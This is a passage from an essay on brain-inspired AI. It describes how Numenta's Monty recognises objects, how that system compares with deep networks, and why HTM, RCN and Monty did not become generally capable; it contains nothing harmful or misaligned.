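In a 2019 podcast interview with the researcher Lex Fridman, Hawkins said he had the right framework for the cortex, with details still to fill in. He expected machines with human-like intelligence in less than 20 years if AI researchers adopted it. He described real neurons as "time-based prediction engines" and added, "I don't think you can build intelligence without them." In his 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*, he argued that the deep learning systems of the day were not intelligent and that the field would have to adopt the brain's principles.

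The deadline of about 2039 is still years away, and the condition will make the forecast hard to score even then. Few AI researchers have adopted the framework, so Hawkins could blame a failure on the lack of adoption. The claim that intelligence requires such neurons is easier to judge. Deep learning systems without them now prove theorems and write large programs, so the claim has held up no better than "No other road will get us there".

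### Sparse networks for sale

While Hawkins worked on the theory, Numenta's business moved towards the method he had argued against. Its engineers took one idea from HTM, sparsity, and applied it to deep networks. In 2019 Subutai Ahmad and Luiz Scheinkman argued that image classifiers with few active units and few connections cope better with noise. Sparsity can also save a great deal of arithmetic. If one weight in ten is not zero and one unit in ten is active, only about one multiplication in a hundred affects the result:

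0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Most chips are bad at skipping zeros scattered through a large table, so Numenta's engineers arranged the zeros in patterns that hardware could exploit. In 2021 they reported speed-ups of up to a hundred times on reconfigurable chips. In 2023 the company started selling software for running language models on ordinary Intel processors, under the old name NuPIC.

Numenta was now earning money by making deep learning cheaper. Its product was useful engineering, and the idea behind it came from neuroscience. But backpropagation still trained the networks, so the product is no evidence for a cortical learning algorithm.

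The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) traces the Monty software back to 2021. Numenta announced the project in 2024, with funding from the Gates Foundation. In January 2025 the project became an independent nonprofit that gives its code away.

Clay and colleagues describe the project as an "alternative, complementary form of AI", a much milder position than Hawkins took in 2004. They list language and the understanding of other minds among the abilities the system should eventually have. They write that it is better to leave multiplying large numbers to calculators and predicting the structure of proteins to deep learning. *On Intelligence* had suggested protein folding as a possible job for a machine modelled on the cortex.

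### What Monty stores

Monty, named after Vernon Mountcastle, is the first software built on the theory. Its sensor modules process raw input, its learning modules play the role of cortical columns, and its motor system moves the sensors. These parts exchange messages in one format, which contains a location, an orientation and, optionally, other features such as colour. Because the format is the same for every sense, a module that learned by touch could in principle vote with one that learned by sight.

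In the main experiments, the sensor is a simulated camera that also measures depth. It is zoomed in on a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, and the learning module never receives a picture of the whole object. For each patch, the sensor module reports three things about the point at its centre:

- its location in space
- the orientation of the surface, given by the direction in which it faces and the directions in which it curves most and least
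- its colour and how strongly it curves

The model of an object is a list of such points, converted into the object's own coordinates:

model = {(xᵢ, Sᵢ, fᵢ)}

where xᵢ is the location of point i on the object, Sᵢ the orientation of the surface there and fᵢ the other features. The module learns by adding a point to the list. It skips points that closely resemble ones it already has, so it stores many where a handle joins a mug and few on a smooth wall.

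Monty contains no neurons, so the way it ties a feature to a location in one step only loosely resembles Hebbian learning. It represents locations with ordinary coordinates, not grid cells. The project's rules allow engineers to depart from biology wherever something else works better. Monty is therefore a test of the theory's ideas about reference frames, movement and voting, but it hardly tests the claims about particular layers of cells.

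### Telling a mug from a soup can

Recognition is a contest between hypotheses. Each one names an object, a rotation R of that object and a location x on it, and each has an evidence score e. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, give the procedure:

1. On the first look, every stored point of every known object is a possible location. For each, the module works out how the object would have to be turned for the stored surface to line up with the sensed surface S, which is R = S · Sᵢ⁻¹. There are usually two answers, because a direction of curvature looks the same after half a turn.
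2. The sensor moves by v. Each hypothesis turns this movement into its own object's coordinates and updates its location: x ← x + R⁻¹ · v.
3. The module compares what it senses with the points stored near the new location, and adjusts the score.
4. It repeats this until one hypothesis leads all others by a set margin, or until it runs out of steps.

In the scoring rule Clay and colleagues give, a hypothesis loses 1 if the model has no point near the new location. Otherwise it gains or loses up to 1 depending on how well the surface orientation matches, and gains up to 1 more if features such as colour match. A colour mismatch never lowers the score, so a system that learned on a red mug can still recognise a blue one.

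Suppose Monty has learned a red mug and a soup can with a blue label, and now senses a blue mug with its handle on the right. A clear colour match scores 0.9, a number invented for this example.

| Hypothesis | First look, at the wall | Further up the wall | On the handle | Outer edge of the handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, handle on the right | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Mug, handle on the left | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
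| Soup can | 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The can hypothesis leads at first because the can's wall has the right shape and colour. When the sensor moves onto the handle, that hypothesis loses a point because it places the sensor in empty air beside the can. The hypothesis of a mug with its handle on the wrong side also loses a point. If Monty requires a lead of 2 points, it stops after the fourth look, having identified both the object and its rotation.

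Monty can choose a movement to tell two likely objects apart, rather than finding a distinguishing feature by luck. It overlays its two leading hypotheses and moves the sensor to the point on the more likely object that is farthest from any part of the other. If Monty thinks an object is probably a mug but might be a can, that point is on the handle. Leadholm and colleagues tested this with a sensor that follows an object's surface like a finger. Choosing points this way raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. The gain was small because following the rims and edges of objects already worked well. The simulator also let the sensor jump straight to the chosen point, which a robot's arm cannot do.

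Some objects look the same from several angles. If the leading hypotheses are all for the same object and the set of likely rotations stays the same for five steps, Monty reports that these rotations are equivalent. This lets it detect that a plain can is round without being given that information.

Voting uses almost the same formula as movement. If a second sensor is at a distance d from the first, the first module shifts its hypothesis by that distance before sending it:

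x′ = x + R⁻¹ · d

A module whose hypothesis places its sensor on the rim can therefore send its neighbour a corresponding hypothesis that places the neighbour's sensor on the handle. The sending module rescales its scores to between −1 and 1, and the receiving module raises the scores of its own hypotheses that put its sensor near the same spot. A second sensor thus provides information that the first would otherwise have to move to get. In the experiments, adding modules greatly reduced the number of steps and left accuracy about the same.

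### Seventy-seven household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on simulated versions of 77 objects from a standard robotics collection, including cups, tools, fruit and boxes of food. Monty learned each one from 14 angles, which correspond to the faces and corners of a cube. Random guessing would be correct 1.3% of the time.

| Condition | Objects identified | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
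| Rotations used in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| The same, with noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, noise and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise shifted each sensed location by about 2 millimetres and each surface direction by about 2 degrees. Monty had not trained on noise or the new rotations, so the small losses are impressive. The rotation errors look slightly smaller than they otherwise might because they were measured only for objects that Monty named correctly and, for symmetrical objects, against the closest of the equivalent rotations.

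The test in the last row removes colour as a clue. Monty still named almost three-quarters of the objects, which shows that it relies mainly on shape, as people do and many deep networks do not. However, its designers built in this preference by letting only shape count against a hypothesis, much as Vicarious built knowledge of outlines into RCN.

An outsider, Goria (2026), has since moved Monty to a different simulator and retrained it there, reporting the results in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*. Monty identified 220 of 231 objects at known rotations (95%), a little below the 98.3% that the project publishes for its own version of that test. With random rotations and noise, it identified 201 or 202 of 231 (about 87%), close to Leadholm's 88.1%. The results therefore do not depend on one simulator. Goria used the project's code, though, rather than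 writing a new implementation as Maltoni did for the first HTM.

### The comparison with vision transformers

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with two vision transformers, deep learning networks that cut a picture into squares and learn how the squares relate to one another. One started from random weights, and the other had already trained on 14 million photographs. Both learned from pictures of the 77 objects that included depth, and had to name each object and give its rotation. Monty had to keep its camera in one place so that, like the networks, it could not look behind an object.

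After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of them at new rotations and the untrained network about 30%. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. The untrained network stayed well behind, and it barely beat chance when limited to one pass through the training pictures, as Monty is. The pretrained network matched Monty at naming objects but was much worse at judging their rotation. Even Monty's estimates of rotation were off by an average of 46 degrees after eight views.

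Monty learned from less data than a network trained from scratch. But hardly anyone with 77 objects and a few pictures of each would train a network from scratch, because pretrained networks are free to download. The pretrained network in this test did as well as Monty at the task most users would care about.

Two choices also put the networks at a disadvantage. The researchers did not randomly alter the training pictures, because they wanted every system to have the same data. Yousef and colleagues had shown with CAPTCHAs how much such alterations can help a network that has few examples. Monty also receives exact locations in space and has built-in knowledge of how a rigid object behaves when it turns, while a general picture classifier has to learn this. Leadholm and colleagues cite deep networks designed to judge an object's position and rotation, but did not test Monty against one. They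 write that they wanted to show what Monty can do and were not arguing that it is better than every other system.

Monty also closely resembles methods used in robotics. A robot that is lost in a building can keep many guesses about where it is, update them all as it moves, and drop those that stop matching what it sees. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that recognising an object in Monty is this kind of problem, with the object in place of the building. They add voting, full rotations in three dimensions and very small sensors to this approach. Monty's success therefore shows that a sound robotics method works well on this task, but it is weaker evidence about whether the cortex uses that method.

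### Learning without forgetting, and the cost

Deep networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Leadholm and colleagues trained Monty and the pretrained transformer on the 77 objects one at a time, without returning to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly as similar objects accumulated, while the transformer forgot most of what it had learned.

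This result follows from Monty's design, which starts a new list for each object and leaves the old lists alone, while the transformer adjusts all its weights for every object. Leadholm and colleagues answer the objection that Monty simply keeps growing by noting that it ended with about 4 million stored numbers, compared with 86 million weights in the transformer. Monty is compact, but any system that stores its examples separately would avoid most forgetting, and the experiment did not compare Monty with another such system, such as a pretrained network that keeps its weights fixed and compares new pictures with stored ones.

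The largest numbers in the paper concern the arithmetic needed for training. Monty used about 528 million times fewer operations than the pretrained transformer, including its pretraining. For the network trained from scratch, the paper prints the ratio as "34,0000", which could mean 34,000 or 340,000. The other figures settle it. Pretraining went through 14 million pictures 90 times, and training from scratch went through 1,078 pictures 75 times:

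(14,000,000 × 90) ÷ (1,078 × 75) ≈ 15,600

528,000,000 ÷ 15,600 ≈ 34,000

The correct figure is therefore 34,000. Somebody who downloads a pretrained network only has to adapt it to the 77 objects. That took 25 passes through the same 1,078 pictures, which by the same reasoning is about 11,000 times as much computation as training Monty. The gap is still huge, but adapting the network would take only a few minutes on a modern graphics processor. The difference would matter for a cheap robot that has to keep learning on a small battery.

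To recognize an object, Monty has to test hypotheses about every object it knows, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of objects. With 10,000 objects, each look would take about 130 times as much computation as with 77, while the computation a transformer needs would hardly change. Maltoni found a similar weakness in the first HTM. Leadholm and colleagues hope to reduce Monty's computation by merging models and by building objects from shared parts.

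They acknowledge the other limits. In these experiments, Monty learned with labels that gave the name and exact rotation of each object. Clay and colleagues describe a mode without labels, in which Monty starts a new model whenever an object fits none of its existing ones, but the 2025 tests did not use it. Every scene contained one rigid, stationary object and nothing else. Monty did not pick anything up, and no module combined parts into larger objects.

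### What is left of the 2004 theory

Monty's most surprising omission, for a reader of *On Intelligence*, would have been time. In the thread *Understanding TBP vs HTM* on the project's forum, Arun asked how Monty relates to the older HTM algorithm. Viviane Clay replied that the models in the current learning modules, unlike HTM, "don't have a temporal component", and that the team was working on one. She wrote that HTM could run inside a learning module if something else kept track of movement. Numenta had tried this a couple of years earlier, but nobody actively maintains the code.

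| Idea in *On Intelligence* | In the Thousand Brains Theory | In Monty's 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|
| One algorithm throughout the cortex | Kept, with a copy in every column | All modules work the same way |
| Understanding means predicting | Kept, with movement added | Kept: a failed prediction counts against a hypothesis |
| Memory stores sequences | Kept, but locations matter more | Absent |
| Stored patterns ignore changing details | Kept, through coordinates fixed to the object | Kept: one model serves every rotation |
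| Simple features at the bottom, whole objects at the top | Replaced by whole objects at every level | Not tested |
| Learning is Hebbian | Kept | Reduced to adding points to a list |

Dropping sequences made sense for objects such as mugs. A finger can cross a mug by any route, and a system that stored sequences of sensations would have to learn each route separately. A system that stores locations can predict what it will feel on a path it has never taken. But Monty's models cannot represent anything that consists of change, such as a tune, a sentence or a stapler closing. In 2004 Hawkins thought that handling time was the first condition for any theory of the brain. In 2019 he still thought that neurons that predict over time were indispensable, though Monty, his most successful program so far, works without them.

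### Goals and new results in 2026

In the Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), Hawkins set three goals for 2026: expanding the community, building a platform and adding capabilities. The journal *Neural Computation* published both the Monty experiments and the revised theory during 2026. The project had also worked on ultrasound, held a robot hackathon and begun modelling objects made of parts. It has proposed modelling behaviour as a series of changes at locations, using separate modules, but as far as Goria knew in November 2026, nobody had built this.

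Goria handled moving objects differently. He gave each of Monty's object models a mass and a centre of gravity, and used the laws of motion to predict how the object would fly when thrown. If the flight didn't match a hypothesis, the hypothesis lost evidence, as it does when a surface doesn't match.

The test used four simulated boxes with identical surfaces and a heavy ball hidden in a different place in each. Unmodified Monty could not distinguish them by their surfaces and scored 25%, which is chance. The extended version scored 79% after three throws. A separate physics program scored 68% when it consulted Monty's hypotheses once, and 84% when it consulted them again after every throw, which is about as good as the extended version. On seven household shapes with hidden weights, the extended version scored 78%. Monty can evidently use motion as evidence, but a separate program can handle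 the physics.

Goria supplied the laws of motion, so Monty did not have to learn them, and the simulator provided precise data on each flight. He also tried a harder problem, in which the boxes had no labels. After reviewing its records, the program correctly sorted 40 encounters among four boxes. It failed with mustard bottles, dividing four kinds into nine.

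## Why these systems did not become generally capable

The two versions of hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), Vicarious's recursive cortical network (RCN) and Monty each handle a narrow range of tasks, and none became able to handle unrelated ones without a redesign. There are at least six possible explanations. The theories of the cortex may have been wrong, or too vague to specify an algorithm. They may have left out the parts of the brain that supply goals. The learning rules may have been too weak to train many layers. Hand-built structure may have worked less well than general methods that use more computing power. The companies may have had too little outside criticism. Or perhaps nobody built the systems large enough to test whether they could become generally capable. Several of these explanations could be true, and some fit one system better than another.

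### What each side could show in 2012

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a network with eight layers and about 60 million weights. They trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Convolution and backpropagation were already decades old. The main novelties were the size of the network and of the training set, the use of graphics cards, and a few tricks such as switching units off at random during training. The organisers scored every entry on the same photographs, so everyone could see AlexNet's lead over the next best team.

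In 2012, Numenta was seven years old. It had published a description of the second HTM without test results, and had used the algorithm to predict which page a website visitor would click next. The first HTM, which Numenta had already abandoned, produced its best published score on photographs, 62% on 101 categories. Vicarious raised $15 million in 2012 but had no public results, and it did not release its CAPTCHA video until the following year.

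The price of hardware did not hold Numenta and Vicarious back in 2012, since three people produced AlexNet, the result that changed the field, with roughly a thousand dollars' worth of graphics cards. The two companies did start at a disadvantage, however, because AlexNet drew on more than twenty years of public work on convolutional networks.

AlexNet only classified photographs, so it was no more general than a CAPTCHA solver. But its method spread to speech, translation and games within a few years, because designers could change the data and the measure of error while keeping much the same training procedure. The question is why the cortical systems could not be adapted in the same way.

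### Theories too loose to fix an algorithm

Hawkins's theory is compatible with very different algorithms, so it leaves most of the decisions to the programmer. It led Numenta to a tree of probabilistic nodes in 2005, then to a layer of cells that learn sequences, and eventually to Monty's lists of points in space. As algorithms, these have almost nothing in common. George also fitted two different algorithms to the same layers of the cortex.

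If looseness was the problem, the biologically justified parts of a program should be no more likely to help than the rest. Two outsiders, Struye and Latré, checked this for the second HTM's taxi forecasts, which became more accurate when they switched off temporal memory, the part that the theory of the neuron describes. Hinton made a similar distinction in The Register's 2014 article *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex*, crediting Hawkins with "great insights about the types of computation the brain must be doing" but calling the algorithms "disappointing" so far.

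Numenta's side argues that biology is needed because there are so many possible algorithms. Hole and Ahmad (2021), in *A thousand brains*, take AI's limited progress over six decades as a sign that few paths lead to general intelligence. The brain is the only working example, so they treat biological plausibility as a strict requirement and warn that mixing in other methods could lead researchers astray. Subutai Ahmad was Numenta's head of research, so this is close to an official position.

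The constraints did not narrow the possibilities to a few, which weakens the argument. They allowed at least three very different designs at Numenta alone and ruled out the deep networks that later succeeded. The premise is also out of date. Hole and Ahmad wrote that the AI programs of 2021 could not even play noughts and crosses without a redesign and a lot of practice, but a current language model can play it, explain the rules and write a program that plays it.

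Hinton recommended the opposite approach, which was to start with something that works, make it more like the brain, and see whether that helps. Hawkins disagreed strongly, because he thought existing methods could never become as general as real intelligence. But even if Hawkins was right about the brain, Hinton's approach has the advantage of testing each borrowed idea separately, whereas Numenta tended to adopt many ideas at once and test them together.

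Still, a loose theory can't be the full explanation. Deep learning began with an even cruder picture of the brain, in which a neuron adds up its inputs, and its developers filled in everything else by trial and error. The looseness explains why Numenta and Vicarious got little advantage from neuroscience, but not why their own trial and error failed to produce comparable results.

### A cortex without goals

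Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI and wrote the essay *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, agrees that the cortex probably runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm. But he objects to treating the cortex as if it could be intelligent more or less by itself. In his account, it works in tight loops with the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help select actions and perhaps also thoughts. The hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards, and without those rewards nothing in the system would make finding food better than meeting a lion.

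In *On Intelligence*, the brain starts a movement by predicting it. Suppose somebody is thirsty and a glass of water is within reach. The prediction "I will pick up the glass" comes true if the brain adopts it, and so does "I will sit still". Neither produces a prediction error, so a system that learns only to predict correctly has no grounds for choosing between them. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to thinking, arguing that a mind breaks a problem into parts, or gives up on a dead end, because doing so has worked before.

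Hawkins had already argued in *A Thousand Brains* that goals are separate from intelligence. He compared the neocortex to a map, which shows how to reach many places but doesn't determine which one to go to. In his example, an older part of the brain signals hunger and the neocortex identifies two routes to food. The older part responds with alarm when the neocortex indicates that one route passes some tigers.

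Byrnes accepts the division but thinks it obscures most of the difficulty, because the older part can't interpret the neocortex's knowledge. For example, a robot whose goal is a colony on Mars needs an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant. Something has to pass the value of the colony back along this chain so that the robot is motivated to find a lubricant, even though the simple goal-setting part has no concept of one. A map doesn't do this, and Hawkins's theory doesn't explain what would.

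Language models provide good evidence that reward matters. They first learn to predict text, and their pretraining loss reflects how well they do it. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. If prediction were enough, models with the same loss should be about equally capable. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures for several OpenAI models. The last column is a score that combines many tests.

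| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best in this group, but o1 and o3 beat it after much more training with rewards. Byrnes's criticism therefore looks right about what a system needs to reach the highest ability.

A lack of goals is a much less convincing explanation for why Numenta's and Vicarious's systems stayed narrow. They fell behind at recognising photographs and forecasting taxi demand, which require no goals. GPT-3 could translate and answer questions after training on prediction alone. Vicarious's Schema Networks did use rewards to plan their moves, but they did not progress beyond variations on Breakout. A cortical system that predicted as well as GPT-3 but could not plan would have fitted this explanation well, but nobody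 built one.

### Credit assignment and local learning

Training a network with many layers requires working out which connections were responsible for a wrong answer and how each should change. This is the credit-assignment problem. Backpropagation solves it, but a simple Hebbian rule does not, as a very small network can show.

Suppose the network has to recognise bats. One hidden unit stands for wings and another for feathers, and the output is wings minus feathers, since an animal with wings and no feathers is probably a bat. The network now sees a bat. The outline of the wings sends a signal of 1 to the wing unit through a weight of 0.5. The fur sends a signal of 1 to the feather unit, which mistakes fur for feathers, also through a weight of 0.5:

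output = (1 × 0.5) − (1 × 0.5) = 0

The correct output is 1. For simplicity, only the two weights into the hidden units can change, and the step size η is 0.1.

The Hebbian rule multiplies the activity at the two ends of each connection, so both weights rise by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Backpropagation asks how each weight affects the error E = ½(output − 1)²:

- wing weight: ∂E/∂w = (0 − 1) × (+1) × 1 = −1, so it rises by 0.1
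- feather weight: ∂E/∂w = (0 − 1) × (−1) × 1 = +1, so it falls by 0.1

| | Wing weight | Feather weight | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hebbian rule | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Backpropagation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.2 |

The Hebbian rule has strengthened the connection that contributes to the mistake along with the one that supports the correct response. It treats them alike because they have the same input, weight and activity. But they need to change in opposite directions, and which way each should change depends on the plus and minus signs in the next layer and on the right answer, neither of which the rule uses. Broadcasting "too low" to the whole network would not help either, because both connections would receive the same signal. The network could try random changes and keep the ones that earn a reward, but this is very slow with millions of weights.

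Depth makes the problem worse. In a network with ten hidden layers of ten units each, a unit in the first layer can influence a single output along a billion paths. Backpropagation adds up the effects of all of them in one backward sweep, which takes only about twice as much computation as computing the output.

Neither HTM had anything equivalent. The first HTM trained each level and froze it before training the next, so errors in the final answer never changed the lower levels. The second HTM was a single layer in Numenta's published tests, and a person had to design its input codes. If weak credit assignment was the cause, such systems should do well when given good features and badly when they have to learn them. This closely fits the record, in which they did well on thin line drawings and hourly counts and badly on photographs and speech.

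The Thousand Brains Theory contains a possible answer. If every column learns complete models of objects, intelligence may not need a long chain of layers that all work towards one result. Monty shows that this can work for household objects. But its engineers chose by hand the features it stores, such as the curvature and colour of a surface, whereas the early layers of a deep network learn which features to use. For speech or text, nobody knows in advance what the right features are.

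### Have other local rules done better?

Many researchers have looked for learning rules that a brain could plausibly use. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a doctoral thesis on one family of such rules, identifies the main challenge as getting local rules to work in networks of more than ten layers on large datasets such as ImageNet. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) collected the strongest results they could find for each family. The table gives some of these results. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten categories, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

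| Rule | How earlier layers learn about errors | Best result | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | Errors travel back through a separate set of learned weights | 76.6% on ImageNet | 77.1% |
| Equilibrium propagation | The network settles twice, the second time nudged towards the right answer | 88.3% on CIFAR-10 | About 0.6 points higher |
| Predictive coding | Neighbouring layers exchange prediction errors | Close to backpropagation in networks of about 15 layers on Tiny-ImageNet | No comparison on full ImageNet |
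| Forward-Forward | They don't; each layer has its own score | 26.2% on ImageNet | 76.2% |

Rules that send some form of error back through the network come close to backpropagation, while the rule that sends nothing back is 50 points behind on ImageNet. Al Mubasher and Awad class the second HTM as a strictly local method, alongside other rules that have not worked at this scale. Engineers have spent far more effort improving backpropagation than any rival, which weakens the comparison, but the pattern is still what we would expect if credit assignment were the obstacle.

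Spiking networks have units that send brief pulses, as real neurons do. Al Mubasher and Awad report that one such network reached 85.65% on ImageNet, but it learned by backpropagation, with a smooth curve in place of the sudden pulse. Spiking networks that learn only from the timing of neighbouring pulses have not been competitive beyond small and medium-sized tests. Brain-like units evidently don't prevent good results when the training method is strong. But the learning rule wasn't the only difference, because the best spiking network also used the overall design of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models.

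The most encouraging recent result for the cortical side is in *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026). They built a hierarchy in which every level predicts its next input and sends its predictions down, much as Hawkins described in 2004, and trained it on natural video. In the main version, each level learned only from its own prediction errors. They then compared the model's activity with brain scans of people looking at 515 pictures. The model's activity resembled that of the human visual cortex significantly more closely than the activity of two standard deep networks did in 7 of 14 comparisons, and significantly less closely in none. Earlier models of this type had consistently fallen short.

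The title overstates what the experiment can show. "Local" here means that no error passes between levels. Each level is a small network that trains by gradients, whereas the second HTM's rule uses only what is available at a single synapse. Versions of the same hierarchy that used ordinary backpropagation throughout resembled the brain about as well, so the local rule does not explain the resemblance. A model can also resemble brain scans without being capable, although this one did classify images much better than earlier networks of its kind.

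Hawkins's theory in *On Intelligence* holds that a region passes up only what it failed to predict. Gütlin and colleagues built this into another version of the model by subtracting the prediction from the input. That version still did well for the early visual areas but much worse for the higher ones. Westerberg's recordings from mice and monkeys had already cast doubt on the same part of the theory.

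The local learning rules people have written down so far, including Numenta's, don't train deep networks well. That doesn't prove local learning must fail, because the cortex learns somehow, and nobody has found a biological version of backpropagation in it.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the best-known argument that research like Vicarious's was bound to be overtaken. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, saw the same pattern repeat over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use ever more computing power outperforms it.

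Sutton's examples include chess, where programs that relied on massive search beat programs that relied on human strategy, and speech recognition, where statistical methods beat rules about words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once searched for edges and simple solid shapes, while modern networks build in only convolution and a few kinds of invariance. He concludes that designers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry, and build in only methods that can discover such things.

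This description almost fits RCN and Monty. RCN had built-in knowledge of contours, surfaces and objects, and Monty has built-in knowledge of three-dimensional space and how rigid bodies behave. Both learned quickly from little data, as Sutton's account would suggest, and both were strongest on problems that matched what their designers had built in. RCN's separation of outline from colour helped it recognise letters but was a handicap on photographs.

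George and his colleagues answered that every efficient learner needs assumptions, and that models like theirs would win in the long run. They were right that learners need assumptions, and convolution is an example of one. The assumptions that remained in use were weak enough to be useful across many kinds of data and didn't stop a network from improving as it grew.

Hawkins could defend himself differently, because a common cortical algorithm would be exactly the kind of general method Sutton recommends. But a well-tuned LSTM beat the second HTM at predicting taxi demand, in a test small enough to run in about a minute. Too much built-in structure can't explain that result, because the second HTM contained very little knowledge about the world apart from its encoders.

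Hardware probably made matters worse. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that AI chips are best at dense arithmetic, in which large tables of numbers are multiplied all at once. Sparse, irregular local updates leave much of the chip idle. Researchers use the term "hardware lottery" for the way an approach can lose because it doesn't suit the available machines. This hardly mattered for the tests Numenta ran, though it would have mattered a great deal if Numenta had tried to train the second HTM on billions of words.

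### Did computing power really decide it?

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seems at first to contradict Sutton. According to 机器之心, he wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had also found rapid progress in software, with developers needing around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

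If better ideas matter this much, Numenta's defenders can fairly say that the field did not succeed just by buying more chips. Sutton's argument still holds, though, for three reasons.

First, 10²⁶ operations is still an enormous amount of compute, some 200 million times the 5 × 10¹⁷ that AlexNet took by a rough estimate. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.

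Second, many of the better ideas only help much at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique that uses only part of a network at a time. It might save about 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but make one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is a real example, since the advantage of transformers grew with model size. A small company testing small systems could have had such an idea and discarded it because the gain looked small.

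Third, "algorithmic progress" covers a lot besides learning algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, estimates that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to less than a factor of ten. It uses the example of nanochat, a small open language model that matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, a saving of about 600-fold. A plausible breakdown is:

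6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (better data) = 600

By these figures, the learning algorithm contributed less than the data. The breakdown is a guess by someone who admits they have no experience training such models, and Kaplan knows far more about how the leading models improved. The two accounts are compatible if most of what Kaplan counts as algorithmic progress came from data, reinforcement learning and ideas that work best at scale.

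Kaplan's evidence fits Sutton's own version of the bitter lesson, because the ideas that drove the progress were mostly ways to learn more from data and computation. It doesn't fit the cruder version, that compute beats ideas. This reflects worse on Numenta and Vicarious than being outspent would, because good ideas mattered a great deal in these years and the ones that worked came mostly from elsewhere.

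### Too little criticism from outside

Numenta and Vicarious mostly designed their own main tests, while vision researchers got a public score every year on ImageNet. George designed the Pictures problem on which the first HTM did best, and Numenta wrote the anomaly benchmark that its own detector won. Vicarious published its CAPTCHA method four years after announcing the result. Without regular outside tests, a team can easily keep refining a component that does nothing. Outsiders did not report until 2020 that temporal memory was making HTM's taxi forecasts worse.

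George said in 2013 that he found publishing constraining. Hawkins had a more substantial reply: the popular tests measured the wrong thing. He told The Register that vision researchers had been "tripped up" for fifty years by studying still images, because eyes and objects are always moving and a system has to learn about time first. Peter Norvig, Google's research director, agreed that time was very important and said that most deep learning of the day ignored it. Andrew Ng admitted that the field had not yet found a satisfactory way to learn from sequences.

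Deep learning researchers then published their work on the problem. Later in 2014, Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google used LSTMs to translate whole sentences from English to French and measured the result on a standard test. The second HTM, available since 2010, was built for sequences. Numenta also published no results on the standard tests for speech and translation, which Hawkins's objection to still images doesn't explain.

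Better feedback would probably have saved both companies several years, but it is less likely to have made their systems general. After Numenta released its code in 2013, outsiders were free to test it on anything, but they mostly used it to detect anomalies. Neither small size nor secrecy necessarily prevents success, since AlexNet's team was tiny and some of the most capable AI systems now come from companies that keep much of their work secret.

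### Never tried at scale

Neural networks disappointed people for decades. Anyone judging them in 2004, as Hawkins did, could have concluded that they had been tried and had failed. They later succeeded with more data and faster chips. Nobody knows whether HTM and its relatives will do the same, but they may be where neural networks were in 1990.

The most charitable explanation is that these systems were never scaled up, and there is some truth in it. Nobody has trained a many-layered version of the second HTM on a large part of the internet or seriously tested RCN on ImageNet, and Monty has learned 77 objects in its main tests. Hole and Ahmad could reasonably say that such small systems provide little evidence about the principles.

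The cortical systems differed from early neural networks in how they scaled. Convolutional networks kept improving as they grew larger, but the cortical systems had problems while still small. The first HTM stored nearly 30 new patterns for every digit it trained on, RCN's inventors conceded that learning complex models of its type remained difficult, and Monty needs more computation for each additional object it learns.

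The second HTM would have had a different problem, because it could treat two things as similar only if its encoder had already given them overlapping codes. Language models handle unfamiliar sentences by learning which contexts are alike. Hawkins and Ahmad estimated that one network could store about 320,000 transitions, whereas GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2.5 billion pairs of neighbouring tokens, before taking any longer context into account. Most of these pairs never occur, and a bigger layer would hold more transitions, but extra storage would not have enabled the second HTM to learn which contexts are alike.

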